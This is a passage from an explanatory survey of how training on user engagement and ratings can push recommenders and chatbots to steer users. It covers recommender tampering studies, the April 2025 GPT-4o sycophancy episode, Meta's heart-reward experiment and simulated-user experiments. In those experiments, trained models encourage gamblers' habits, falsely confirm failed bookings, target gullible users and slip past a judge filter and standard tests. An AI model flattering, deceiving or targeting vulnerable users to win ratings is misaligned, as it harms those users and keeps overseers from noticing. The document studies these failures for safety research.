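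"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" proposes a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate groups of users so that no learner benefits from the changes it caused. The remedy largely worked in the small game but failed in the news simulation.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, distinguish two ways a recommendation can raise later rewards. It can match the user's current opinions and get a click, or it can change those opinions so that later recommendations get more clicks. User tampering is learnable if a system can raise its reward in the second way.

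A trained policy exploits tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations left opinions unchanged. This definition excludes policies that influence people only by accident.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system trained by Q-learning makes 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each time partisan users see an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rises, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on research suggesting that heavy exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

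The learned policy spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying a left-wing user's political leaning. It then showed mostly right-wing articles for a quarter and mostly left-wing articles for the remaining half. It did the opposite for right-wing users. For centrists, whom it could not polarise, it recommended what they already liked.

The researchers compared this policy with a crude rule that recommends at random for ten turns and then keeps recommending the source with the best record. The rule earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy even though a safer one would have done about as well. The same result suggests that designers could have ruled out tampering with little loss of reward, at least in this simulation.

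### Objectives that ignore changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues penalize large shifts in users' tastes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead calculate the reward as if the recommendation had not affected the user's tastes. They describe tastes as delicate, meaning that designers can't easily specify which ones to reward and that deliberately influencing them can easily do harm.

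Let *Z(a)* be the tastes that follow from recommendation *a*, and *Z(d)* the tastes that would follow from a default recommendation *d*. The two kinds of training differ in one term:

ordinary objective: maximise reward(*a*, *Z(a)*)

path-specific objective: maximise reward(*a*, *Z(d)*)

In the news example, suppose the default leaves the reader's tastes mixed. Training then credits the crime stories with 0.3 clicks per visit, or 3.0 over ten visits, and serving her mixed tastes scores higher over any number of visits. If she comes to like crime stories because a friend lends her detective novels, the calculation starts from her new tastes, and the site can recommend crime stories.

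Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a version of Krueger's news simulation. They shielded users' interests in this way but not their loyalty to the service, because they considered it fine for a recommender to earn loyalty through good service. As the default, they tried a random policy, a simple rule for how tastes develop, and tastes frozen at their starting point. Across 100 runs, all three reduced the drift in interests. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, and there was no noticeable effect on loyalty.

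The drift continued, however, because these simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their interests, and an accurate policy changed them faster because it showed them the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a further condition, stability, under which removing the incentive makes a system safe only if influence without an incentive is unlikely to do harm. If the articles that best suit a man's present views also radicalise him, a system can radicalise him without any incentive to change his views.

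The calculation also needs *Z(d)*, the tastes this user would have had after recommendations they never received. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine the effect the objective requires, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They also need to update the default as people change. As Kasirzadeh and Evans point out, this requires distinguishing natural changes in taste from those the system caused, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

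### Changes that people welcome

One objection to this work is that all recommendation changes tastes. Lending a friend a jazz record may change the friend's taste in music, and Pinterest deliberately rewards images that lead people to new interests. Krueger and colleagues answer that removing a system's reward for changing people is different from rewarding it for keeping them the same. People should remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

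Path-specific objectives account for this distinction, unlike a penalty based on initial tastes, which favors recommendations that match those tastes even after they have changed. Carroll and colleagues agree that a system should not try to keep people's preferences static, which is one reason they combined several measures.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that these methods leave out what the user thinks of the change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care how their tastes change. They may welcome a change that comes from study but resent the same change if a company caused it without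 their permission.

A causal model might show that a music service changed a woman's taste from pop to opera, but not whether she had always hoped to like opera. If she had, both baselines from Carroll and colleagues could penalise the service for a change she wanted.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for their consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn audiences before they watch. Asking beforehand avoids relying on approval that the change itself produced. The recommender could also show users its estimate of their preferences so that they can correct it.

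But a system could change people's meta-preferences first and then obtain their sincere consent. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this and don't know how easy it would be, though they argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy.

Consent is also hard to obtain in practice. A single recommendation barely changes a user, so users would have to consent to the likely effect of months of recommendations. To describe that effect honestly, the company would need a far better model of how users respond than the one in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

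### The missing evidence from real platforms

The other main objection is that all these demonstrations are simulations. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Part of the reason, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), is that outsiders can hardly study a deployed recommender without its owner's permission, which owners rarely give for research that might embarrass them. The paper also covers language models, which can learn manipulation from human text or from training on people's approval.

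To show that a deployed system steers its users, researchers would have to establish that its recommendations change people and that training favoured those recommendations because of the change. The experiment by Stray and colleagues provides some evidence that feeds can change people, since altered feeds slightly changed participants' feelings about the political parties. But the researchers designed those feeds by hand, so the experiment offers no evidence about what training for engagement would select.

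A recommender may also fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data or training. At Spotify, noise hid the effect of a better banner policy on total podcast listening. A system trained on equally noisy data would be unlikely to learn that showing a user crime stories for a month had increased its reward in the spring. The noise that makes long-run training difficult therefore also gives users some protection against steering.

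That protection is likely to weaken as methods improve, because surrogates and user-response models are designed to get around the noise. A policy that controls a whole feed also has much more influence than one that chooses a single banner. As the 2023 paper notes, a recommender can't make anyone addicted in a single step, but training over many steps gives it more opportunities to do so.

Companies could test a recommender for steering without exposing anybody to a new policy. Based on Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation, they could train the same recommender twice against a user-response model learned from their logs, once letting the simulated users' tastes respond to recommendations and once preventing this. If the two policies recommend different things, the first is making use of its effect on users' tastes. The result would depend on how accurate the user-response model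 is, and Carroll and colleagues' model was least accurate on the policy that steered.

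## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and its thumbs-up reward

The demonstrations of steering in recommenders were done in simulations. In April 2025, a reward based on users' reactions probably contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, a live product that 500 million people used each week.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In a mild example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot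 replied that it had potential.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### How one more reward can tip the balance

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with rewards from several sources. They cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but the simplest way to combine rewards is a weighted sum:

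total reward = w₁ × reward 1 + w₂ × reward 2 + …

Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and under the existing rewards an honest reply scores 0.20 more than a flattering one. The flattering reply scores 0.4 higher on a new thumbs-up reward, which has a weight of 0.3, so the honest reply's lead shrinks by 0.12. A second change, such as newer training data, reduces the lead by another 0.10.

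The effect on behaviour depends on β, the strength of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. (OpenAI also used this penalty for InstructGPT.) Full training multiplies the odds of an honest reply over a flattering one by e^(lead/β). The table assumes that the model started equally likely to give either reply and that β is 0.05.

| Changes made | Honest reply's lead | Chance of the flattering reply |
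|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 2% |
| Thumbs-up reward only | 0.08 | 17% |
| Other change only | 0.10 | 12% |
| Both | −0.02 | 60% |

Someone who tested either change alone would find a model that was still honest most of the time. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them. It says that each change in the April update had looked beneficial, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Any new reward that favours flattery offsets part of the primary reward, even if the primary reward's weight stays the same.

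### What OpenAI did and didn't establish about the cause

OpenAI did not isolate the cause of the sycophancy. Its early assessment was that several changes each "may have played a part", including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

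Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that teams at the company concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

But the version that OpenAI restored on 28 April was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". The restored version dated from March, so the reward that OpenAI introduced in April can't explain its sycophancy. Users' approval may still have influenced the earlier versions in other ways. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers also trained GPT-4o updates on millions of users'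 choices between pairs of answers.

To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with each change left out in turn and compare the results. It doesn't appear to have published such a comparison, although other researchers have run controlled experiments on training with simulated users' ratings.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when Meta varied the weight on users' reactions in training a chatbot. The reaction it used was the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on hearts but the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

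| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The word "bye" appears in the table because people often give a heart at the end of a friendly chat. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

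People give hearts to about one message in a thousand, so the 28% rise means about 280 more hearts per million messages. The training changed the tone of replies for everyone to get more reactions from a small minority. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals.

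Han and colleagues had picked hearts partly because they seemed a good surrogate for retention. Users whose share of replies given a heart on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up the figure was 5%. But this correlation is observational, like the one Pinterest found between long sessions and quick returns. The researchers say retention itself is much harder to model, and they suspect that the goodbyes would earn more hearts but reduce long-term use.

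Before this training, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users, across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not directly trained to earn hearts. After the training, the model still predicted the direction of the gains, but its scores could not show whether a heart was still a sign of a good reply.

### Why the checks did not stop the release

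Before releasing the April update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022.

The update also did better in the A/B test, which measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. A model trained partly to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test even if its advice has got worse, so the test was not an independent check on the reward.

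According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people in the test were also more likely to come back to the new version each day. This complicates OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Return visits are a longer-run outcome than a thumbs-up, and the new version did better on both. Kuaishou's return-time reward might well have favoured it too. Users might still have tired of the flattery after some months, as Pandora's listeners slowly gave up on a service with too many ads, but a short test could not have shown this.

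An average would also hide harm to a small group. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused their condition. If an update had made all of them stop using ChatGPT, the overall return rate would have fallen by at most 0.07 percentage points. At the 80% return rate used earlier, an experimenter would need about five million users in each group to detect a drop that small. If the update instead made them use ChatGPT more, an experimenter who judged it by the return rate would count the harm as a success.

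Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that this one "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner found the model too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. OpenAI's managers released it despite these concerns because the data showed that users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

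### What OpenAI promised to measure

The company added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

These are changes to testing. OpenAI addressed training in its first post, where it said it was revising how it used feedback in order to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company judges success by whether people leave "having done what you came for", more than by clicks or time spent. OpenAI said it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

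These measures would give different results for the woman with the tax question. But a man who asks for reassurance about his marriage every night could count as a success on both, since he returns daily and may feel each time that he got what he wanted. The post treats return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, but in the April test they had favoured the model that OpenAI then withdrew.

As of October 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published how it calculates long-term satisfaction, how it decides that someone has done what they came for, or whether either measure is used as a reward in training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers describe a reward model that can give a reply to a safety-related prompt a higher helpfulness score if the reply supports the user's underlying well-being and goals, for example by suggesting a safe alternative.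 But the model's only inputs are the prompt and the final reply, so it scores how helpful the reply looks before the user has acted on it.

Companies can train chatbots to increase return visits. Chai Research, which runs a chatbot platform, claims that training on human feedback raised its user retention by over 30%. OpenAI also has commercial reasons to want more visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 its head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

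OpenAI seems to have reduced sycophancy. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports the company's claim that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. It also cites outside studies that found later models safer than GPT-4o or less likely to reinforce delusions. The company could have done this by testing for sycophancy and penalising it directly, so the improvement isn't evidence that a reward for long-term satisfaction works.

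The response to GPT-4o's retirement suggests that a reward based on long-term satisfaction could go wrong as well. OpenAI tried to replace the model in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after protests, and withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Mint's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* describes a man who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide and was still grateful many months later. By then there were 13 lawsuits over users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breaks or, in at least one case, killed somebody else. A survey of long-term satisfaction would record the man's gratitude but could not reach the users who had died.

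### Messages found in long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines what chatbots wrote to 19 users who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. The logs, many of them collected through a support group, contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Of the messages with a recorded model, 81% involved GPT-4o. Many of the logs span more than a year, so they don't isolate the April version, which was live for only a few days.

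The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a language model label every message in the logs. On average across participants, 65% of the chatbot's messages affirmed or encouraged the user. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

They then examined how much longer a conversation went on after each kind of message, using this regression:

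log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message is of this kind, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

The ratio of the remaining conversation length with such a message to the length without one is e^β₁. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long. It was also longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, apparently by more than half, though the paper's wording is unclear. Claims about the chatbot's abilities and the grand significance of the user's ideas were also among the strongest predictors of a longer conversation.

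Some of these labels are less reliable than others. In samples of 20 messages of each kind, the language model agreed with the majority of human raters 95% of the time on the chatbot's romantic interest and its claims to sentience, but only 55% of the time on its claims about its abilities and on grand significance.

The regression also can't show that the messages made conversations longer. Because it compares messages at the same relative position, it in effect compares the total lengths of conversations. At the halfway point, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left and one of 100 has 50. If romance never came up before the 300th message, every romantic message would belong to a conversation of at least 300 messages, far above the median of 14. The estimated effect could then be large and positive even if romance cut those conversations short.

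The regression also has no term for differences between people. A lonely man with free evenings, for example, may both write longer and fall in love more easily. The logs include no comparison group of unharmed users. Moore and colleagues say that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

Even if the messages did prolong conversations, researchers could not tell from the logs whether training for engagement produced them. A chatbot might declare its love because the user asked for a role-play, or because it had learned from human writing how people answer a declaration of love. The data fit these explanations at least partly, since after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do so within the next three messages. To connect the behaviour to a reward, researchers would have to train models with and without that reward and randomly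 assign people to them, ideally for weeks.

A developer who rewarded conversation length could still end up with more declarations of love. If these messages keep people talking, training on actual lengths would favour them directly. Even if they don't, the developer might train a reward model on logs like these to predict length from a single reply. That model would score declarations of love highly because they are common in long conversations, and training against it would then produce more of them. Observational surrogates are unsafe to train on because they can reward behaviour that is correlated with an outcome but doesn't cause it.

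A reward for the total number of messages would also depend heavily on a few people. The longest conversation in the study had 5,067 messages, the same number as 362 conversations of median length combined. One participant accounted for 31% of all messages.

OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent. But that same participant started 984 conversations over 583 days, an average of 1.7 a day, and would probably rank among ChatGPT's most satisfied users on a measure based on daily return visits.

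## Language models trained on the ratings of simulated users

OpenAI could not tell how much its thumbs-up reward had contributed to ChatGPT's flattery, because it had changed several things in the same update. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes a more controlled experiment from the year before that update. The researchers trained language models with users' ratings as the only reward and compared each model's behaviour before and after training. They used other language models as the users because the training might have harmed real people.

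The researchers were looking for feedback gaming, their term for getting good ratings by harmful means such as deception. A user is gameable if such means work on them.

### The settings and the training loop

The experiment covered four kinds of conversation, each one or two exchanges long:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user with a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent anger wants permission to carry on | Encourage the habit |
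| Booking | A user wants a ticket or a table, and the booking software fails out of the user's sight | Claim that the booking went through, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user tries it |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals their political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

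Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. The main model in training was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Another copy of it, prompted to take the user's point of view, usually played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In the advice setting, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did this instead. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If the simulated user had a 60% chance of giving a 7 and a 40% chance of giving a 9, the reply scored 7.8.

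In each round of training, the model held 160 conversations, each from a different opening. The ten with the highest ratings counted as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely. KTO suits thumbs ratings because it can learn from single replies, whereas DPO needs two replies to the same message. The researchers repeated the process with each updated model until ratings stopped rising and kept the version with the highest ratings, as they expected a company would.

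### What the models learned

In the first experiments, every simulated user was gameable. Before training, the model mostly behaved well, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling her pharmacy's medication to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to avoid getting caught.

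This surprised the researchers, because their method finds new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies, and safety training should have made harmful replies rare. Harmful behaviour also increased in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A simpler method that trained only on the highest-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

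### Why training favours targeting a small minority

Not all real users are gameable, and many people in therapy would value a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. Gameable users gave high ratings for encouragement, and the others rated replies more sensibly. Each user's message came with background notes, like those an assistant with a memory might keep. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

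Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users shrank.

To see why, suppose that manipulation adds 0.5 to a gameable user's rating and takes 0.5 off anyone else's:

| Policy | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Change in mean rating |
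|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manipulates everyone | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48 |
| Manipulates only the 2% | +0.5 | 0 | 0.02 × 0.5 = +0.01 |

Training therefore discourages general manipulation and rewards targeted manipulation. A company that watched the average rating would see no warning, because the average would rise by 0.01 on a ten-point scale, which is probably too small a change to notice.

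Such a small gain can still shape the model, because this training method selects individual conversations rather than using the average. If 2% of users are gameable, a round of 160 conversations includes about three of them. If the model happens to encourage all three and they give it top ratings, they supply three of the ten positive examples, or 30% of what the model learns to imitate.

### How well the model must know its users

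Targeting also requires the model to recognise whom to target. Let *q* be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the model can see about them. Manipulating that user raises the expected rating if:

q × gain with a gameable user > (1 − q) × loss with any other user

If the gain and the loss are each 0.5, *q* must exceed one half. When only 2% of users are gameable, a clue raises *q* above one half only if it is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. Notes that describe someone as gullible easily meet this condition, because the researchers wrote such notes only for gameable users.

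Williams and colleagues also tried subtler clues about which users were gameable, as half of them were. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to manipulate users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes hinted that the gameable users were gullible. The researchers suggest that a description like "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful, so it tries fewer harmful replies. In another version there were no notes, and the users' messages barely distinguished the two groups. The model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two exchanges.

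In the hardest version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their later responses. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. If only 2% of users were gameable, the ratings above imply that this behavior would change the mean rating by 0.02 × 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.5, or about −0.09, so training would push the model to become more selective or to stop behaving harmfully. The 2% result therefore depends on the model having strong clues about its users. An assistant that remembers months of conversation is much more likely to have such clues than one that sees a single message.

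### When the model can't tell users apart

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users hide what they want. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to be empathetic, using the simulated user's emotional state at the end of the conversation as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from 0% to 50%.

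They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half the writers to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault writers that they were in the right. Training without validation-seekers left that figure almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3–4 points.

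The trained models still distinguished writers who were at fault from those who weren't at least as well as before, but they agreed more readily with both. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong helped writers only a little. The rate at which it wrongly sided with them rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for writers who didn't ask.

When the researchers revealed users' goals during training, the model responded differently depending on those goals. It sided with at least 96% of writers who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most of the others.

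The way ratings average across users helps to explain the difference. If a share *p* of users want validation and the model can't identify them, validating everyone raises the average rating when *p* × gain is greater than (1 − *p*) × loss, where gain is the rise in those users' ratings and loss is the fall in everyone else's. In RLVER, the existing training environment that the researchers adapted, the share is 24.6%, so the condition holds if the loss is less than about a third of the gain. The model also had few chances to learn that some users prefer candour, because it rarely produced replies that challenged them during training. Hiding users' traits from a model can therefore prevent targeting, but it may leave people who wanted an honest answer worse off.

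### Safety training, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They first mixed examples from public safety datasets into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

They then had GPT-4o-mini act as a judge and remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. The filter often helped, but none of its four versions was consistently the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the clear cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely confirming bookings and instead discouraged people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The judge was worse at spotting this tactic, which also hid the software failure.

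Standard tests missed most of the damage. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another. A second checks whether it praises an argument or a poem more when the user says they like it. A toxicity test measures how often a model completes sentences in a toxic way. Training on gameable users often left all these scores unchanged, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

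These tests don't trigger the behaviour because they include no gullible gambler asking for permission. Security researchers call a harmful response to a particular cue a backdoor. They usually worry about attackers planting one, but here ordinary training on ratings created it. Adding safety data improved the test scores but left the harmful therapy advice largely in place, so a developer who relied on the scores would have wrongly concluded that the safeguard worked.

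Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in existing tests. Their Qwen models' scores on a standard sycophancy test stayed within about 4 points of the original, while the rate at which the models sided with writers who were at fault rose by 6–25 points. The change also didn't show up on a test of emotional validation, because most warm replies were scored as validating even if they told the writer what he or she had done wrong. A more useful test would separate people who are at fault from those who aren't, and include some who ask for honesty.

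### A partial replication with other models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and made half of the users gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than others. Larger models targeted gameable users more in the advice and politics settings but less in the therapy setting, where some hardly targeted them at all.

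The therapy prompts told the model that it was a therapist and that the user was easily influenced. In the advice setting, the model had to infer that the user was easily influenced from how eagerly their message sought approval. When the researchers made the advice setting more like therapy in both respects, the results became more like the therapy results. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit signs that a user needs care, but are also better at noticing and exploiting subtle ones.

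Safety training seems to explain the protection in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models. The training algorithm may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues generated five replies to each message and rewarded the better ones, so the model could learn from a harmful reply only if one appeared among those five. The 2024 method picked the best of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply was more likely to be selected. How reliably feedback gaming appears therefore depends on the model, the setting and possibly the algorithm. The models' behaviour before training gave little indication of which would go wrong.

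### How far the results apply to real users

In all these experiments, the researchers built the users' susceptibility into the simulation. The experiments therefore show what training on ratings does if such users exist, but they don't measure how many there are. Williams and colleagues also concede that some details of their simulations are unrealistic. For example, the booking software always fails, and users who follow harmful advice go on to have a good experience.

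Simulated users may also welcome flattery more than people do. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared models' conversations with real people to their conversations with simulated users. The simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first response and became more so, while real people changed only gently.

Real conversations give some evidence that gameable users exist. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions got thumbs-up more often than average. Feedback of this kind rewards gaming, but the study doesn't show that vulnerable users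 gave those ratings or that training on them caused Claude's behaviour. The first two authors worked at Anthropic.

The 2024 paper also drew support from a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training appeared to make models better at misleading human judges. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll later showed that this support was weak. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code had cut stories so short that 86–88% of the questions about them were unanswerable. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the part of the study that used human judges. They still expect training on users' ratings to create an incentive to mislead, but they distinguish it from training on paid raters' judgments, where the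 model usually knows nothing about the person judging its reply and so can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a live chatbot whose developers found users' ratings too easy to game for a different reason. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so long answers had a higher predicted chance of a thumbs-up than useful questions did. After a failed experiment, the developers decided against training the chatbot directly on these predictions and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

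### Whether a longer horizon would help

Williams and colleagues tried counting ratings up to ten steps ahead. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with horizons of one or two steps. They suspect that their algorithm was too weak to exploit the longer horizon, so this result is not evidence that longer horizons are safe.

The booking setting shows how a longer horizon could help. A traveller who is falsely told he has a ticket gives a good rating today, but would give a terrible one at the airport. Training that counted the later rating would discourage the lie.

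In the advice setting, by contrast, users who took the harmful action gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so counting those ratings rewarded the model for influencing what users did. More exchanges can also make gameable users easier to identify, as happened when the opening messages revealed little about them.

Suppose that encouraging a gambler raises his rating tonight by 0.5 and lowers next month's by 1.0, once he has lost the money. Training that counts both ratings favours honesty, because encouragement lowers the total by 0.5. But if the model can persuade him that he was just unlucky, next month's rating may also rise by 0.5 instead of falling. Encouragement then raises the total by 1.0, twice the gain that myopic training would count from tonight's rating alone. The model might also change what he wants, as the simulated recommender did with its users.

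A longer horizon therefore helps most when later ratings reflect facts that the model can't hide from users, such as a missing ticket. Sharma and colleagues found that some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude soon regretted it and complained that the words weren't theirs. But most of those who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed still held them. The first group's later ratings would probably reflect their regret, but the second group could still rate their conversations as successes.

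## CollabLLM and scoring a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation

Williams and colleagues used simulated users to show how training on ratings can go wrong, but simulated users can also help train an assistant on how its replies affect the rest of a conversation. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for an essay about optimism without specifying its length, tone or readers. A rater who sees only the chatbot's next message will probably prefer a finished essay to a question about the tone. If the essay turns out to be wrong for its readers, the student may spend half an hour correcting it, and the rating won't reflect that work.

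*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that scores a reply by simulating several ways the conversation might continue and judging each resulting conversation as a whole.

### The multiturn-aware reward

Each time the assistant has to reply, the method goes through five steps:

1. Sample several candidate replies.
2. After each candidate, let a user simulator write the user's next message and let the assistant answer it. Continue for up to *w* turns, or until the simulated user ends the chat.
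3. Score the whole conversation, including the part that came before the candidate reply.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times for each candidate and average the scores.
5. Train the assistant to prefer candidates with high averages.

Wu and colleagues call the average the multiturn-aware reward, or MR:

MR(m) = expected value of R(h + m + f), over the continuations f that could follow m

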